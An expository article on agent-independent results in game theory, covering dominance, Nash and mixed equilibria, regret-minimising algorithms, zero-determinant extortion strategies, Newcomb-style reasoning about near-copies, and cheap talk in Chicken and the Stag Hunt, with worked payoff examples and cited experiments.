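# Agent-Independent Results on Incentives, Commitment and Communication in Multi-Agent Games

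## What is a game, and what does a theorem about one assume of the players?

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which the best choice for one party depends on what other parties choose. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the subject its first general form in 1944. Economists, social scientists and biologists adopted it, and computer scientists now apply it to software agents, including language models.

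An *agent-independent result* follows from the rules of an interaction, what the players want, and a stated minimal assumption about the players, without drawing on the psychology or training of any particular player. Much other research that uses game theory concerns particular players, such as how often people cooperate with strangers or how a given language model bargains. Agent-independent results cover what players can achieve by talking, by binding themselves in advance, by inspecting one another's inner workings, and by accepting rules that a designer wrote. They all use the same few terms.

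### The parts of a game

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) defines a game as a triple ⟨N, (Sᵢ), (uᵢ)⟩, where N is a finite set of players, Sᵢ is the set of actions available to player i, and uᵢ is a function that assigns a number to every combination of actions the players might take. This number is player i's *payoff*, and a higher payoff represents an outcome that the player prefers.

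In the simplest games the players choose simultaneously, meaning that each chooses without knowing what the others have chosen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* gives the example of two firms that settle their marketing plans months apart. The firms still move simultaneously as long as neither knows the other's plan when it decides.

### A game with one equilibrium

The best-known game is the *Prisoner's Dilemma*. A prosecutor holds two prisoners in separate cells and offers each a reward for confessing against the other. Staying silent counts as cooperating (with the other prisoner) and confessing as defecting. The row player's payoff comes first in each cell:

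| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the column player cooperates, the row player gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the column player defects, the row player gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defection is therefore *strictly dominant*, meaning it gives a higher payoff than every alternative whatever the others do. The table is symmetric, so the same holds for the column player, and both end up with 1.

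A *Nash equilibrium*, named after the mathematician John Nash, is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. One can find the equilibria of a small game by checking each cell. At mutual cooperation, either player gains by switching, from 3 to 5. Where one cooperates and the other defects, the cooperator gains by switching, from 0 to 1. At mutual defection, a player who switches drops from 1 to 0. Mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium, although both players would be better off at mutual cooperation. Moving there would be a *Pareto improvement*, a change that makes at least one player better off and none worse off.

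The argument for defection assumes very little about the players. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) points out, each player needs to know only its own payoffs. Defection gives a player a higher payoff even if it doesn't know what the other player wants or whether the other player is clever.

### Games with several

Most games are less obliging. In the *Stag Hunt*, which takes its name from a passage in Rousseau, two hunters can bring down a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone:

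| | Other hunts stag | Other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunt stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Hunt hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Neither action is dominant, since stag is better if the other hunter chooses stag (4 against 3) and hare is better if the other chooses hare (3 against 0). Two of the four cells, stag-stag and hare-hare, are equilibria. A hunter who switches alone falls from 4 to 3 in the first and from 3 to 0 in the second. In the other two cells, the hunter who chose stag would gain by switching to hare.

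Both hunters prefer the stag equilibrium but may not reach it. If a hunter thinks the other will hunt stag with probability p, hunting stag has an expected payoff of 4p and hunting hare always yields 3, so stag is the better choice only when p is above 3/4. A hunter who has no idea what the other will do, and treats both choices as equally likely, expects 2 from stag and chooses hare. A player's *security level* is the highest payoff it can guarantee itself whatever the others do. Here it is 3, by hunting hare, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma it is 1.

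In *Chicken*, two drivers speed towards each other and each can swerve or go straight. Exchanging the two lowest payoffs of the Prisoner's Dilemma produces it:

| | Other swerves | Other goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Swerve** | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
| **Go straight** | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |

If the other driver swerves, a driver gets 5 by going straight and 3 by swerving. If the other goes straight, a driver gets 1 by swerving and 0 by going straight. Each driver therefore wants to do the opposite of the other, and the two equilibria are the cells where exactly one driver swerves. Unlike the hunters, the drivers disagree about which equilibrium they prefer. Moving from either equilibrium to the other, or to the cell where both swerve, is not a Pareto improvement, because the driver who was getting 5 would drop to 1 or 3.

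Players may also randomise by using a *mixed strategy*, which assigns a probability to each action. In matching pennies, the standard example, two players each show heads or tails. One wins if the coins match, and the other wins if they differ. No pair of definite choices is an equilibrium, because the loser would always have done better by showing the other side. If each player shows heads with probability one half, neither can gain by changing strategy. Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium if mixed strategies are allowed.

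Chicken and the Stag Hunt each have a mixed equilibrium besides the two already found. In Chicken, suppose the other driver swerves with probability q. Swerving then has an expected payoff of 3q + 1(1 − q) = 1 + 2q, and going straight has an expected payoff of 5q. These are equal at q = 1/3. When both drivers swerve with probability 1/3, neither can do better by changing strategy, each expects 5/3, and they crash with probability 4/9. In the Stag Hunt's mixed equilibrium, each hunter hunts stag with probability 3/4.

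These last calculations use the sizes of the payoffs, but the search through the cells used only their order, so any other numbers in the same order would have given the same answer.

### What a payoff has to contain

Unselfish players can face a Prisoner's Dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two saints, neither of whom cares much about herself. One wants to feed the children of Calcutta, the other the children of Bogotá. An aid agency will give most if both name the same city, less if each names the other's city, and least if each names her own. Each saint does better for her children by naming her own city, whatever the other names, but both would prefer the outcome in which each names the other's city to the one in which each names her own, so they are in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

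A payoff stands for everything a player cares about in an outcome, including money, the other player's welfare and a clean conscience. Payoffs can therefore differ from the prizes an experimenter hands out, and the same prizes can put different players in different games. Suppose the prizes are 5, 3, 1 and 0, as in the first table, but each player values a unit of the other's prize at w units of its own. Defecting against a cooperator is still worth 5, since the other gets nothing. Mutual cooperation is now worth 3 + 3w, cooperating alone 5w, and mutual defection 1 + w. At w = 1/2, these payoffs are 5, 4.5, 2.5 and 1.5, so the game is Chicken. When w exceeds 2/3, cooperation is strictly dominant.

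A dislike of lying can also change which game the players are in. Suppose two purely self-interested players promise each other to cooperate, and a player who breaks the promise loses 3 to guilt if the partner kept it, but nothing if the partner broke it too. Defecting against a cooperator now yields 5 − 3 = 2, and the other payoffs stay the same. The result is a Stag Hunt: 3 for mutual cooperation, 2 for defecting against a cooperator, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating against a defector. If the players cooperate, they do not refute the theorem that defection is dominant in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because they are not playing a Prisoner's Dilemma.

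This can seem to let the theorist dismiss any example of cooperation by saying that the payoffs must have been different. One tradition in economics, going back to Paul Samuelson's work of 1938, accepts something close to this. It defines a player's utility as whatever the player's behaviour consistently promotes, so "agents maximise their utility" is true by definition. Lehtinen (2011), in *The Revealed-Preference Interpretation of Payoffs in Game Theory*, argued that this is conceptually impossible for games, and that the idea of an experimental procedure for finding out players' payoffs is misleading. In the first table, for example, the row player's choice only moves the outcome up or down within a column, so no player ever chooses between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, even though preferring the former is part of what makes the game a dilemma.

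It seems better to treat the theorem as a conditional: if these are the payoffs, defection is dominant. Experiments cannot refute that conditional, but they can refute the claim that a given payoff table describes what particular players want. Anyone who makes or denies that claim needs evidence beyond the one choice in dispute, and gathering it can take time. In experiments meant to present a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma (one played a single time), people tend to cooperate at first and defect after some rounds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes this to habits from everyday life, where most such encounters recur, and concludes that experimenters cannot be sure they have set up the intended game until behaviour has settled.

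### Facts about games and facts about agents

Defection is dominant in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma because it yields 5 rather than 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 rather than 0 if the other player defects. This is a fact about the game, and anyone can check it from the payoffs. Somebody has to run the model to establish a fact about an agent, such as "this model cooperates 40% of the time" (an invented figure), and it may stop being true with the next version or a differently worded prompt.

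A theorem about a game and a finding about how players behave are easy to confuse when they agree. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models in four social dilemmas, games in which everyone gains if all cooperate but each player is tempted to free-ride. In the unmodified one-shot games, all the models defected throughout, as the theory would lead us to expect of capable players who want the stated payoffs. This result is useful evidence about those six models, but it adds no support to the theorem, which was already proved. If every model had cooperated in every trial, the theorem would still hold, because 5 is more than 3. We would instead have to ask whether the models cared about something besides the points, misread the rules, or did not choose by expected consequences at all.

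### What "sufficiently strategic" means

Predicting behaviour from a fact about a game requires assumptions about the players. A *strategic agent* understands the rules, has stable preferences over outcomes, and picks the action it expects to best satisfy those preferences, given its beliefs about the other players. An agent is *sufficiently* strategic for a given theorem if it meets the parts of this definition that the theorem's proof uses.

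The definition does not require players to be selfish or to deliberate consciously. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, natural, cultural or market selection can give the relevant dispositions to a player that never calculates anything, and many theorists want the theory to cover bees, firms and countries as well as people.

The definition combines several assumptions, and an agent can meet some of them and fail others. For example, a language model might state the rules of a game perfectly but have preferences that shift with the wording of the question, and a person with firm preferences may badly misjudge the opponent. Theorems also differ in how many of these assumptions they need, and some need additional ones. In the trust game that Tewolde and colleagues used, one player decides whether to invest and the other decides whether to share the returns. Investing gives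 the investor 10 if the partner shares and 0 if not, while holding back gives 6 if the partner chooses to share and 4 if not. The investor therefore has no dominant action. The partner does, because keeping the returns gives 20 rather than 10 if the investor invests, and 4 rather than 2 otherwise. The investor can conclude that investing is a mistake, but only by knowing the partner's payoffs and expecting the partner to act on them. A player in the Prisoner's Dilemma needs neither to conclude that defecting is best, because defecting is a dominant action.

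The dominance argument assumes that the other player's action stays fixed while a player compares its own options. Suppose the other player is a near-copy that makes the same choice with probability r. A player who treats its own choice as evidence about the copy's expects 3r from cooperating and 5(1 − r) + r = 5 − 4r from defecting, so cooperating has the higher expected payoff once r exceeds 5/7. The opposing view is that the choice does not cause the copy to do anything, and that defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the copy does. Philosophers have argued over this for decades, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that each view still has committed supporters. "The action it expects to serve them best" is compatible with both views, but the theorem about defection predicts behaviour only under the causal one.

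In the Stag Hunt, rationality does not determine what the hunters will do, even if both are strategic, each is certain that the other is, each is certain that the other is certain, and so on. A hunter's best choice is still to hunt stag if it thinks the other will do so with probability above 3/4, and to hunt hare if it thinks the probability is lower. A player has no reason to play its part in an equilibrium unless it expects the others to play theirs, and the definition of a strategic agent does not imply that it will expect this.

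## In what sense can a result hold for every strategic agent?

A few theorems about games assume nothing about the opponent, which could be a grandmaster, a coin or a faulty program. Others hold only if every player avoids plainly inferior actions, if the players also trust one another to do so, or if each player has correct beliefs about the others. Each added assumption excludes some agents, so which agents "every strategic agent" includes depends on the theorem's assumptions.

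### Guarantees against any opponent

Suppose a footballer taking a penalty scores with these probabilities, depending on the side of the kick and the side to which the goalkeeper dives (both as the kicker sees them):

| | Keeper dives left | Keeper dives right |
|---|---|---|
| **Kick left** | 58% | 95% |
| **Kick right** | 93% | 70% |

A kicker who always goes right can be sure of scoring only 70% of the time, because a keeper who notices will always dive right. A kicker who goes left at random 38% of the time scores about 80% of the time, whether the keeper dives left (0.38 × 58% + 0.62 × 93%) or right (0.38 × 95% + 0.62 × 70%). This is the kicker's security level when randomising is an option. The keeper can hold any kicker to the same 80% by diving left at random 42% of the time. Von Neumann proved in 1928 that the two players' guarantees are always equal in finite two-player *zero-sum*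 games, where one side's gain is the other's loss.

The kicker's 80% holds whether or not the keeper is rational, provided the kicker's random choices stay private. A keeper with access to the same random numbers could dive the right way every time and reduce the scoring rate to about 65%. Outside zero-sum games, a player's security level can also be well below what both players could get by cooperating. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the security level is 1, while mutual cooperation gives each player 3.

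The kicker needed to know all four percentages in advance. *Hedge*, an algorithm that Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire proposed, does almost as well by trial and error in a repeated game. The player gives each action a weight and chooses actions with probabilities proportional to the weights. After each round, the player works out how well every action would have done against the opponent's latest move, and shrinks the weights of those that would have done badly.

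The measure of success is *regret*, which *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) defines as the player's total loss minus the total loss of the single action that was best in hindsight. *Periodicity in Hedge-myopic system and an asymmetric NE-solving paradigm* (2024) states that if losses lie between 0 and 1, the expected regret of Hedge after T rounds with K actions is at most √((T/2) ln K). With two actions, this bound is 5.9 after 100 rounds, or 0.059 per round, and 59 after 10,000 rounds, or 0.006 per round. With a thousand actions, the 10,000-round bound rises only to 186. Gravin, Peres and Sivan (2016), in *Tight Lower Bounds for Multiplicative Weights Algorithmic Families*, constructed opponents that force this much regret on the algorithm, so a sharper analysis could not lower the bound.

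According to *Adaptive Game Playing Using Multiplicative Weights*, bounds of this kind hold for any opponent and also yield a new proof of von Neumann's theorem. The penalty example shows the connection. Always shooting at one of the two sides would have scored at least 80% of the time against whatever mixture of dives the keeper used, so a kicker using Hedge expects to score at least 79% of 10,000 penalties.

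Regret compares the player's actions against a fixed record of the opponent's moves, but a real opponent might have moved differently if the player had. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, the opponent might play *tit-for-tat*, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. A player who always cooperates against tit-for-tat scores 3 a round. Defecting against the same record of constant cooperation would have scored 5, so the cooperator's regret is 2 points a round. A player who always defects scores 5 in the first round and 1 in each round after that. The defector has no regret, because defection is the best reply to any fixed record, but over many rounds scores only about a third as much as the cooperator.

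Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games*, use the same example with payoffs a fifth as large. Two players who minimise regret converge on mutual defection and get 0.2 each, while two tit-for-tat players get 0.6 each. Liu and colleagues propose a different measure of regret, in which the opponent's moves can change along with the player's. The guarantee then no longer covers every opponent, because if opponents may react to the history in any way, regret on the new measure grows in proportion to the number of rounds in the worst case. For example, if an opponent punishes a player for ever for one opening move, the player learns which opening was right only when it is too late. Liu and colleagues therefore restrict how much the players' strategies can depend on the distant past.

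Arora, Dinitz and Marinov (2018), in *Policy Regret in Repeated Games*, had already found settings in which any sequence of play that does well on the old measure does badly on one that allows for reactions, and vice versa. They also showed that the conflict disappears if the opponent also uses a suitable learning algorithm, but that is again an assumption about the opponent.

### Forcing a ratio

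A player can also exploit how its own moves respond to the opponent's. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, found strategies that fix a linear relation between the two players' average payoffs, whatever the opponent does. In one of them, player X cooperates with probability 11/13 if both players cooperated in the previous round, 1/2 if only X did, 7/26 if only Y did, and 0 if neither did. In the long run, X's average payoff then exceeds 1, the payoff for mutual defection, by three times as much as Y's does.

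They proved this with determinants and called the family *zero-determinant strategies*, but we can also check it by counting X's switches. Over many rounds, X must switch from cooperating to defecting as often as from defecting to cooperating, give or take one switch. So the changes in X's probability of cooperating from one round to the next must average zero.

| Last round | Chance that X cooperates next | Change, in 26ths | X's surplus | Y's surplus | X's surplus − 3 × Y's |
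|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 | −4 | 2 | 2 | −4 |
| Only X cooperated | 1/2 | −13 | −1 | 4 | −13 |
| Only Y cooperated | 7/26 | +7 | 4 | −1 | +7 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The change in the third column is the new probability minus 1 if X had just cooperated, and minus 0 if X had just defected. The third and last columns contain the same numbers, so if one averages zero, the other does too, and X's average surplus is three times Y's. The argument doesn't depend on Y's strategy, so it holds even if Y can remember the last thousand rounds.

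X has fixed the ratio of the two surpluses, but their size depends on Y. If Y always cooperates, X averages 3.73 and Y 1.91. If Y tosses a coin each round, they average 2.56 and 1.52. If Y always defects, both get 1, and the ratio still holds because both surpluses are zero. Both also get 1 if Y plays tit-for-tat, which keeps the two averages equal, because equal surpluses satisfy X's ratio only when they are zero. X can't average less than 1 in the long run, since the payoffs in every cell add up to at least 2 and the two surpluses therefore can't both be negative. But 1 is only X's security level, which X could have guaranteed by always defecting.

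X can fix Y's average at any value from 1 to 3. For example, the probabilities (3/4, 1/4, 1/2, 1/4), in the same order, fix Y's average at exactly 2. Press and Dyson also proved that X cannot fix its own average in this way.

How much X gains from extortion depends on what kind of player Y is. Press and Dyson found that in their simulations, an opponent who kept making small changes to raise its own score always ended up cooperating fully, but they did not prove that this must happen. An opponent who realises that X might relent can refuse to cooperate and wait. X is then in an ultimatum game, in which one side proposes a division and the other can reject it, leaving both worse off.

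*Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports that computer programs using such strategies in the laboratory imposed the predicted relation on people's scores. The extortionate programs did better than generous ones when the game was long enough and people knew they were playing a computer, and more than half of the extortionate programs eventually averaged more than the payoff for mutual cooperation. One could have predicted the relation from a theorem, but not how many programs would exceed that payoff.

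Extortionate strategies do less well against each other. If both players use the threefold strategy, each player's surplus must be three times the other's, so both surpluses are zero. *Evolution of strategies in iterated games* therefore describes extortionate strategies as individually powerful but unable to dominate an evolving population.

### Avoiding dominated actions

These guarantees describe what a strategy achieves if a player uses it. Predicting what players will do requires an assumption about how they choose. The mildest is that nobody takes a strictly dominated action, meaning one that gives a lower payoff than some alternative whatever the other players do.

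Ten neighbours each decide whether to pay 10 towards a shared garden. Each payment produces benefits worth 30, shared equally among all ten, so a neighbour who pays gets 3 of it back. Paying is a dominated action because it leaves a neighbour 7 worse off however many of the others pay. Each neighbour would gain 20 if everyone paid, but gains nothing if everyone avoids the dominated action. Predicting that no one pays assumes that agents avoid dominated actions, and auctions in which an honest bid is never worse than any other bid rely on nearly the same assumption.

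The assumption seems almost too weak to dispute, but those who would cooperate with a near-copy in the Prisoner's Dilemma do dispute it.

Lewis (1979) sharpened the dispute by arguing, in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, that the two problems are the same. In Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969, you can take or leave a transparent box containing a thousand dollars. You also receive a million if and only if a reliable predictor has predicted that you will leave the thousand. Nothing you do now affects the prediction. Lewis observed that one good way to predict your choice is to put a replica of you in the same situation and watch. The replica could be an atom-for-atom duplicate, a pattern of bits in a computer, or another person who thinks somewhat as you do. If you and that other person each get a million exactly when the other leaves the thousand, the two of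 you are in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

Suppose you think the replica will match your choice with probability r. If you treat your choice as evidence about the replica's, declining has an expected value of r million, and taking the thousand has an expected value of (1 − r) million plus a thousand. Declining is better once r exceeds 0.5005, so the replica only has to match your choice slightly more often than a coin flip would. With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, the threshold was 5/7, because the gain from defecting is much larger relative to the value of the other player's cooperation.

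Douglas Hofstadter gave another argument for cooperation in his 1983 columns for *Scientific American*. He called players *superrational* if they assume that equally rational players in a symmetric situation will reach the same answer. Such players compare only the payoffs from mutual cooperation (3) and mutual defection (1), so they cooperate. A forum post, *Rational Agents Cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, extends the argument to imperfect copies and raises the question of whether it would become rational to defect against a replica if its hair were a different colour.

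Lewis would have taken the thousand on causal grounds, even if he had been certain that his partner would choose as he did. The high probability that cooperators meet cooperators tells you what your partner is probably like, but gives you no way to change what your partner does. The taunt that people who reason this way end up with less money gave Lewis the title of a later paper, *Why Ain'cha Rich?* That paper traces the disagreement to what each side thinks is on offer. Those who leave the thousand believe they are choosing between a million and a thousand, while Lewis believed that nobody in this position has a choice about the million.

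Leslie (1991) thought Lewis had underestimated his own examples. If a perfect double would throw a stone whenever you do, you "quasi-cause" the double's throw by throwing one yourself. Leslie conceded that this isn't true causation but held that it is just as good for making sure something gets done.

The prediction that players avoid dominated actions therefore holds only if they judge actions solely by what they cause, or if their choices are only weak evidence of what others will choose. Let a be the chance of meeting a cooperator given that you cooperate, and b the chance given that you defect. With the usual payoffs, cooperating has an expected payoff of 3a and defecting 5b + (1 − b) = 1 + 4b, so a player who treats their own choice as evidence should cooperate only if a is greater than (1 + 4b)/3. If b is 1/4, a must exceed 2/3, and if b is 1/2 or more, no value of a is high enough.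 Two strangers with no particular reason to think alike should defect on either theory, but two copies of one program might cooperate.

### Believing that the others are rational

Suppose two players each choose a number from 0 to 100, and each loses the square of the distance between its own number and half the other's. Half the other's number is at most 50, so 50 strictly dominates everything above it. If all we assume is that players avoid dominated actions, we can predict only that both numbers will be 50 or less.

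A player who believes that the other avoids dominated actions can go further. The other's number is then at most 50, and half of that is 25, so the player has no reason to choose anything above 25. If each also believes that the other has reasoned this far, the limit falls to 12.5. Seven such steps bring it below 1. If the players are rational, believe one another to be rational, believe that they believe it, and so on without end, they have *common belief in rationality* and can only choose 0.

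In separate 1984 papers, Douglas Bernheim and David Pearce identified the actions that this kind of reasoning does not rule out, and called them *rationalizable*. Tommy Tan and Sérgio Werlang later formally proved the link between rationalizability and common belief in rationality. Many applications need only one or two steps of this reasoning. In the trust game from *CoopEval*, for example, the investor only had to expect the partner to act on its own payoffs.

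A fully rational player can still depart from the prediction. Someone who expects the other player to pick at random, with an average of 50, should choose 25. In this game, a small doubt has a small effect. If you think there is a 10% chance that the other player picks at random and otherwise expect 0, your best number is 2.5. In other games, a slight doubt can change which action is best, particularly when being wrong about the other player leads to a large loss.

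Common belief in rationality rules out neither action in Chicken, just as in the Stag Hunt. A driver can reason that the other driver will swerve because he expects her to go straight, and that he expects this because he thinks she expects him to swerve, and so on. He can reason the same way about her. If both do, they go straight and crash, though each is rational and sure that the other is. Each is wrong about what the other will do, and equilibrium rules out such mistakes.

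### Holding correct beliefs about the others

Aumann and Brandenburger (1995), in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, asked what players would have to know for their play to be an equilibrium. They began by observing that if each player is rational, knows its own payoffs and knows which actions the others are choosing, the actions form a Nash equilibrium, because each is a best reply to the rest. The players don't need to know that the others are rational.

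But players who move simultaneously seldom know one another's actions, so the main theorems are about *conjectures*, the probabilities that a player assigns to the others' actions. With two players, the conjectures form a Nash equilibrium if both players know the payoffs, know that both are rational, and know each other's conjectures. Here, to "know" something means to assign it probability 1.

Chicken shows how these conditions rule out other beliefs. Suppose Ann thinks that Bob will swerve with probability 1/2. Going straight is worth 2.5 to her and swerving 2, so she will go straight. Bob knows her conjecture, her payoffs and that she is rational, so he is certain that she will go straight. Ann knows that Bob is certain of this and that he is rational, so she must be certain that he will swerve, which contradicts her conjecture of 1/2. The only conjectures that meet the conditions are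 those of Chicken's three equilibria. In the mixed equilibrium, both drivers may still go straight and crash, because the theorem guarantees that their beliefs are in equilibrium but doesn't determine their choices.

The result requires further assumptions when there are three or more players. Aumann and Brandenburger proved it for players who have a *common prior*, meaning that they would agree on every probability if they had the same information. Their proof also assumes that the players' conjectures are *common knowledge*, meaning that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on. As before, the players must know the payoffs and one another's rationality.

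An example from Aumann and Brandenburger shows why such strong assumptions are needed. Rowena and Colin play matching pennies while Matt bets on them. He gets 3 if he bets on a match and is right, 0 if he is wrong, and 2 if he abstains. In equilibrium the coins match half the time, so the bet is worth 1.5 and Matt abstains. In the example, Matt's information leads him to think a match has probability 3/4, although he still considers each coin equally likely to show heads or tails. The bet is now worth 2.25, so he takes it. The players are not in equilibrium, even though they have a common prior, their rationality is common knowledge, and each knows the others' conjectures. The only missing condition is common knowledge of the conjectures, and no finite number of layers of "everyone knows that everyone knows" can replace it.

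Aumann and Brandenburger suggested that a player can sometimes know what another player thinks. In their example, a car buyer knows the salesman's statistics on how customers bargain, and so knows his conjecture about her. They were cautious about how much this example shows. They also stressed that their conditions are sufficient but not necessary, because players can reach an equilibrium by accident while knowing very little. Repeated play can also lead to equilibrium. When all the players minimise regret, their average behaviour settles into coarse correlated equilibria, a wider class than Nash equilibria. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only coarse correlated equilibrium is mutual defection.

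### Some equilibrium or every equilibrium

Even with the players in equilibrium, it matters whether a theorem is about some equilibrium or about all of them.

In the endlessly repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, two tit-for-tat players average 3 each. Neither can improve on that, because a defection earns 5 once and tit-for-tat then defects until the other player cooperates and gets 0 for that round. This is a cooperative equilibrium. But two players who always defect are also in equilibrium, with 1 each, and *folk theorems* show that many outcomes in between can be sustained in equilibrium too. Repetition therefore makes cooperation possible, but it does not guarantee that strategic players will cooperate.

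If the players know that they will meet exactly 100 times, they defect in every round in every equilibrium. Suppose there were an equilibrium in which a player sometimes cooperates, and take the last round in which a player might do so. That player would get at least 1 more by defecting in that round. In all later rounds both players were going to defect and get 1 each per round, and the player can still guarantee itself at least that much by continuing to defect. It therefore gains by switching, so this was not an equilibrium. The result limits what players can achieve in any equilibrium.

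A possibility result shows that some equilibrium has a given outcome, but the players still have to find that equilibrium. A limit applies to every equilibrium, but not to players who are out of equilibrium. In Chicken, for example, some equilibria involve no crash, and the chance of a crash is at most 4/9 in any equilibrium. But if each driver is sure that the other will swerve, both drive straight and crash with certainty.

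## What can messages change when they bind nobody?

Two drivers who each expect the other to swerve could avoid a crash by talking beforehand, if either had a reason to believe the other. *Cheap talk* means messages that bind nobody, can't be verified and don't directly affect payoffs. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, argued that a speaker can still have a reason to be truthful, because a misled listener may take an action that also hurts the speaker. They rejected both the view of some economists that such messages give nobody a reason to tell the truth and the assumption of others that players who can talk will reach an equilibrium that is as good for them as any other.

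### Promises in the Prisoner's Dilemma

Suppose the two prisoners can talk for as long as they like before choosing simultaneously. A strategy now specifies what a player says at each point in the conversation and which action it takes after each possible conversation. The payoffs are still 5, 3, 1 and 0 and depend only on the actions.

Suppose that in some equilibrium a player sometimes cooperates after a conversation that has a positive chance of occurring. That player could say the same things and then defect. The other player would hear the same words, so it would say and do the same things as before. Defection is strictly dominant, so the player would gain by this change, which contradicts the assumption of equilibrium. Both players therefore defect in every equilibrium, just as they would without communication. The same proof works for any one-shot game in which every player has a strictly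 dominant action.

Like the original argument for defection, the proof doesn't cover players who treat their own choice as evidence about a near-copy's choice, or players whose guilt at breaking a promise turns the game into a Stag Hunt. A conversation can also change the game if it includes a threat that the speaker can carry out. Farrell and Rabin give the example of a prisoner who credibly threatens to kill a partner who confesses.

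Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, had students in Barcelona play a Prisoner's Dilemma in which one player in each pair, the sender, first marked an intended action on a slip of paper. In 71 of 90 pairings, the sender promised to cooperate. Only 7 of those 71 senders then cooperated, and 6 of the 71 receivers did. Most senders were therefore willing to break a written promise, but Charness ran no version of this game without messages, so the result doesn't show whether the promises had any effect.

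### Plans worth announcing

Talk is most useful when players want the same thing and don't know how to get it. In an example from Farrell and Rabin, Susan and Roberto want to eat together, and their town has three equally good restaurants. Each gets 3 if they meet at one of these and 0 if they go to different ones. If both pick one at random, they meet a third of the time, so each expects 1. If Susan says "I'm off to Eatery 2", each can expect 3.

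Farrell and Rabin identify two properties that make her message credible. It is *self-committing* because, if she thinks Roberto believes it, she has a reason to do what she said. It is also *self-signalling* because she wants him to believe it if and only if it is true. A promise to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma has neither property, because the speaker does better by breaking it and wants the other player to believe it whether or not it is true.

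The town also has a worse restaurant at the railway station, where each would get 1 if they met. People who had agreed to meet but forgotten to say where might all think of the station. Talk improves on such a convention because the speaker can choose the place that suits the occasion.

In Chicken, the announcement "I'm going straight" is self-committing. If the other driver believes it and swerves, the speaker does best to go straight. But it isn't self-signalling. A driver who secretly plans to swerve gets 3 if the other swerves and 1 if not, so this driver would also want to announce it. If both drivers announce it at once, they still don't know who will give way.

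They could instead use messages to simulate a coin toss. Each driver says "heads" or "tails" at the same moment. If the words match, Ann goes straight and Bob swerves, and if they differ, Bob goes straight and Ann swerves. Neither can shift the odds as long as the other chooses a word at random. Either result is an equilibrium, so neither driver gains by ignoring it. Each driver's expected payoff is 3, the average of 5 and 1, compared with 5/3 in the mixed equilibrium, and they never crash.

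Farrell and Rabin describe a scheme like this for a similar game but doubt that people would settle on it, because each player is more likely to argue for the equilibrium it prefers. They cite a result of Rabin's that limits the losses from such arguments. With enough rounds of talk, every player gets at least as much in any plausible equilibrium as it would in the other player's favourite equilibrium. In Chicken this minimum is only 1, which a driver can already guarantee by swerving without any talk.

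### Aumann's objection

In the Stag Hunt described earlier, a hunter who goes after hare gets 3 whatever the other hunter does, and so has nothing to gain by lying. Robert Aumann published an example in 1990 in which this is no longer true:

| | Other hunts stag | Other hunts rabbits |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunt stag** | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| **Hunt rabbits** | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

A hunter who goes after rabbits alone gets 8 instead of 7, because nobody competes for them. The message "I will hunt stag" is still self-committing, since a hunter whose partner believes it gets 9 by keeping to it and 8 otherwise. But a hunter who plans to hunt rabbits also wants the partner to believe the message, because the rabbit hunter then gets 8 instead of 7. Both kinds of hunter would send it, and Aumann concluded that an agreement to hunt stag "conveys no information about what the players will do". Trusting the message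 is also risky, because if the partner hunts stag with probability p, hunting stag has an expected payoff of 9p and hunting rabbits has one of 7 + p, so stag is better only when p exceeds 7/8.

Farrell and Rabin took this argument seriously but suspected that talk would help the hunters anyway. Farrell had suggested in 1988 that the effect of talk depends on whether the speaker chooses the action or the message first. A hunter who has already decided on rabbits will announce stag only to get the partner to hunt it. A hunter who hasn't decided yet may reason that the partner will probably believe the message and that hunting stag will then be best, and so announce stag and hunt it.

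Both accounts are consistent with equilibrium. In one equilibrium the hunters ignore messages and hunt rabbits, and in another they announce stag and hunt it. Aumann's objection is therefore about which equilibrium to expect, and experiments can help answer that.

Charness tested it with three sets of payoffs, one of which was Aumann's multiplied by ten. The players changed partners over ten rounds, and in each pair one player sent a written message about the intended action. In another version, the sender committed to an action on paper before writing the message, and the receiver knew the order.

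| | Players choosing stag | Pairs in which both chose stag |
|---|---|---|
| No messages | 35% | 16% |
| Message, then action | 91% | 86% |
| Action, then message | 47% | 38% |

With Aumann's payoffs, both players chose stag in 86% of pairs with messages and 17% without, which is strong evidence that the messages carried information. As Farrell had suggested, it also mattered whether senders chose their action or their message first. When they chose their action first, two of the six groups of players hunted stag almost throughout, two soon settled on rabbits and two remained mixed. A conservative statistical test, which treated each group as one observation, could not distinguish these results from those without messages.

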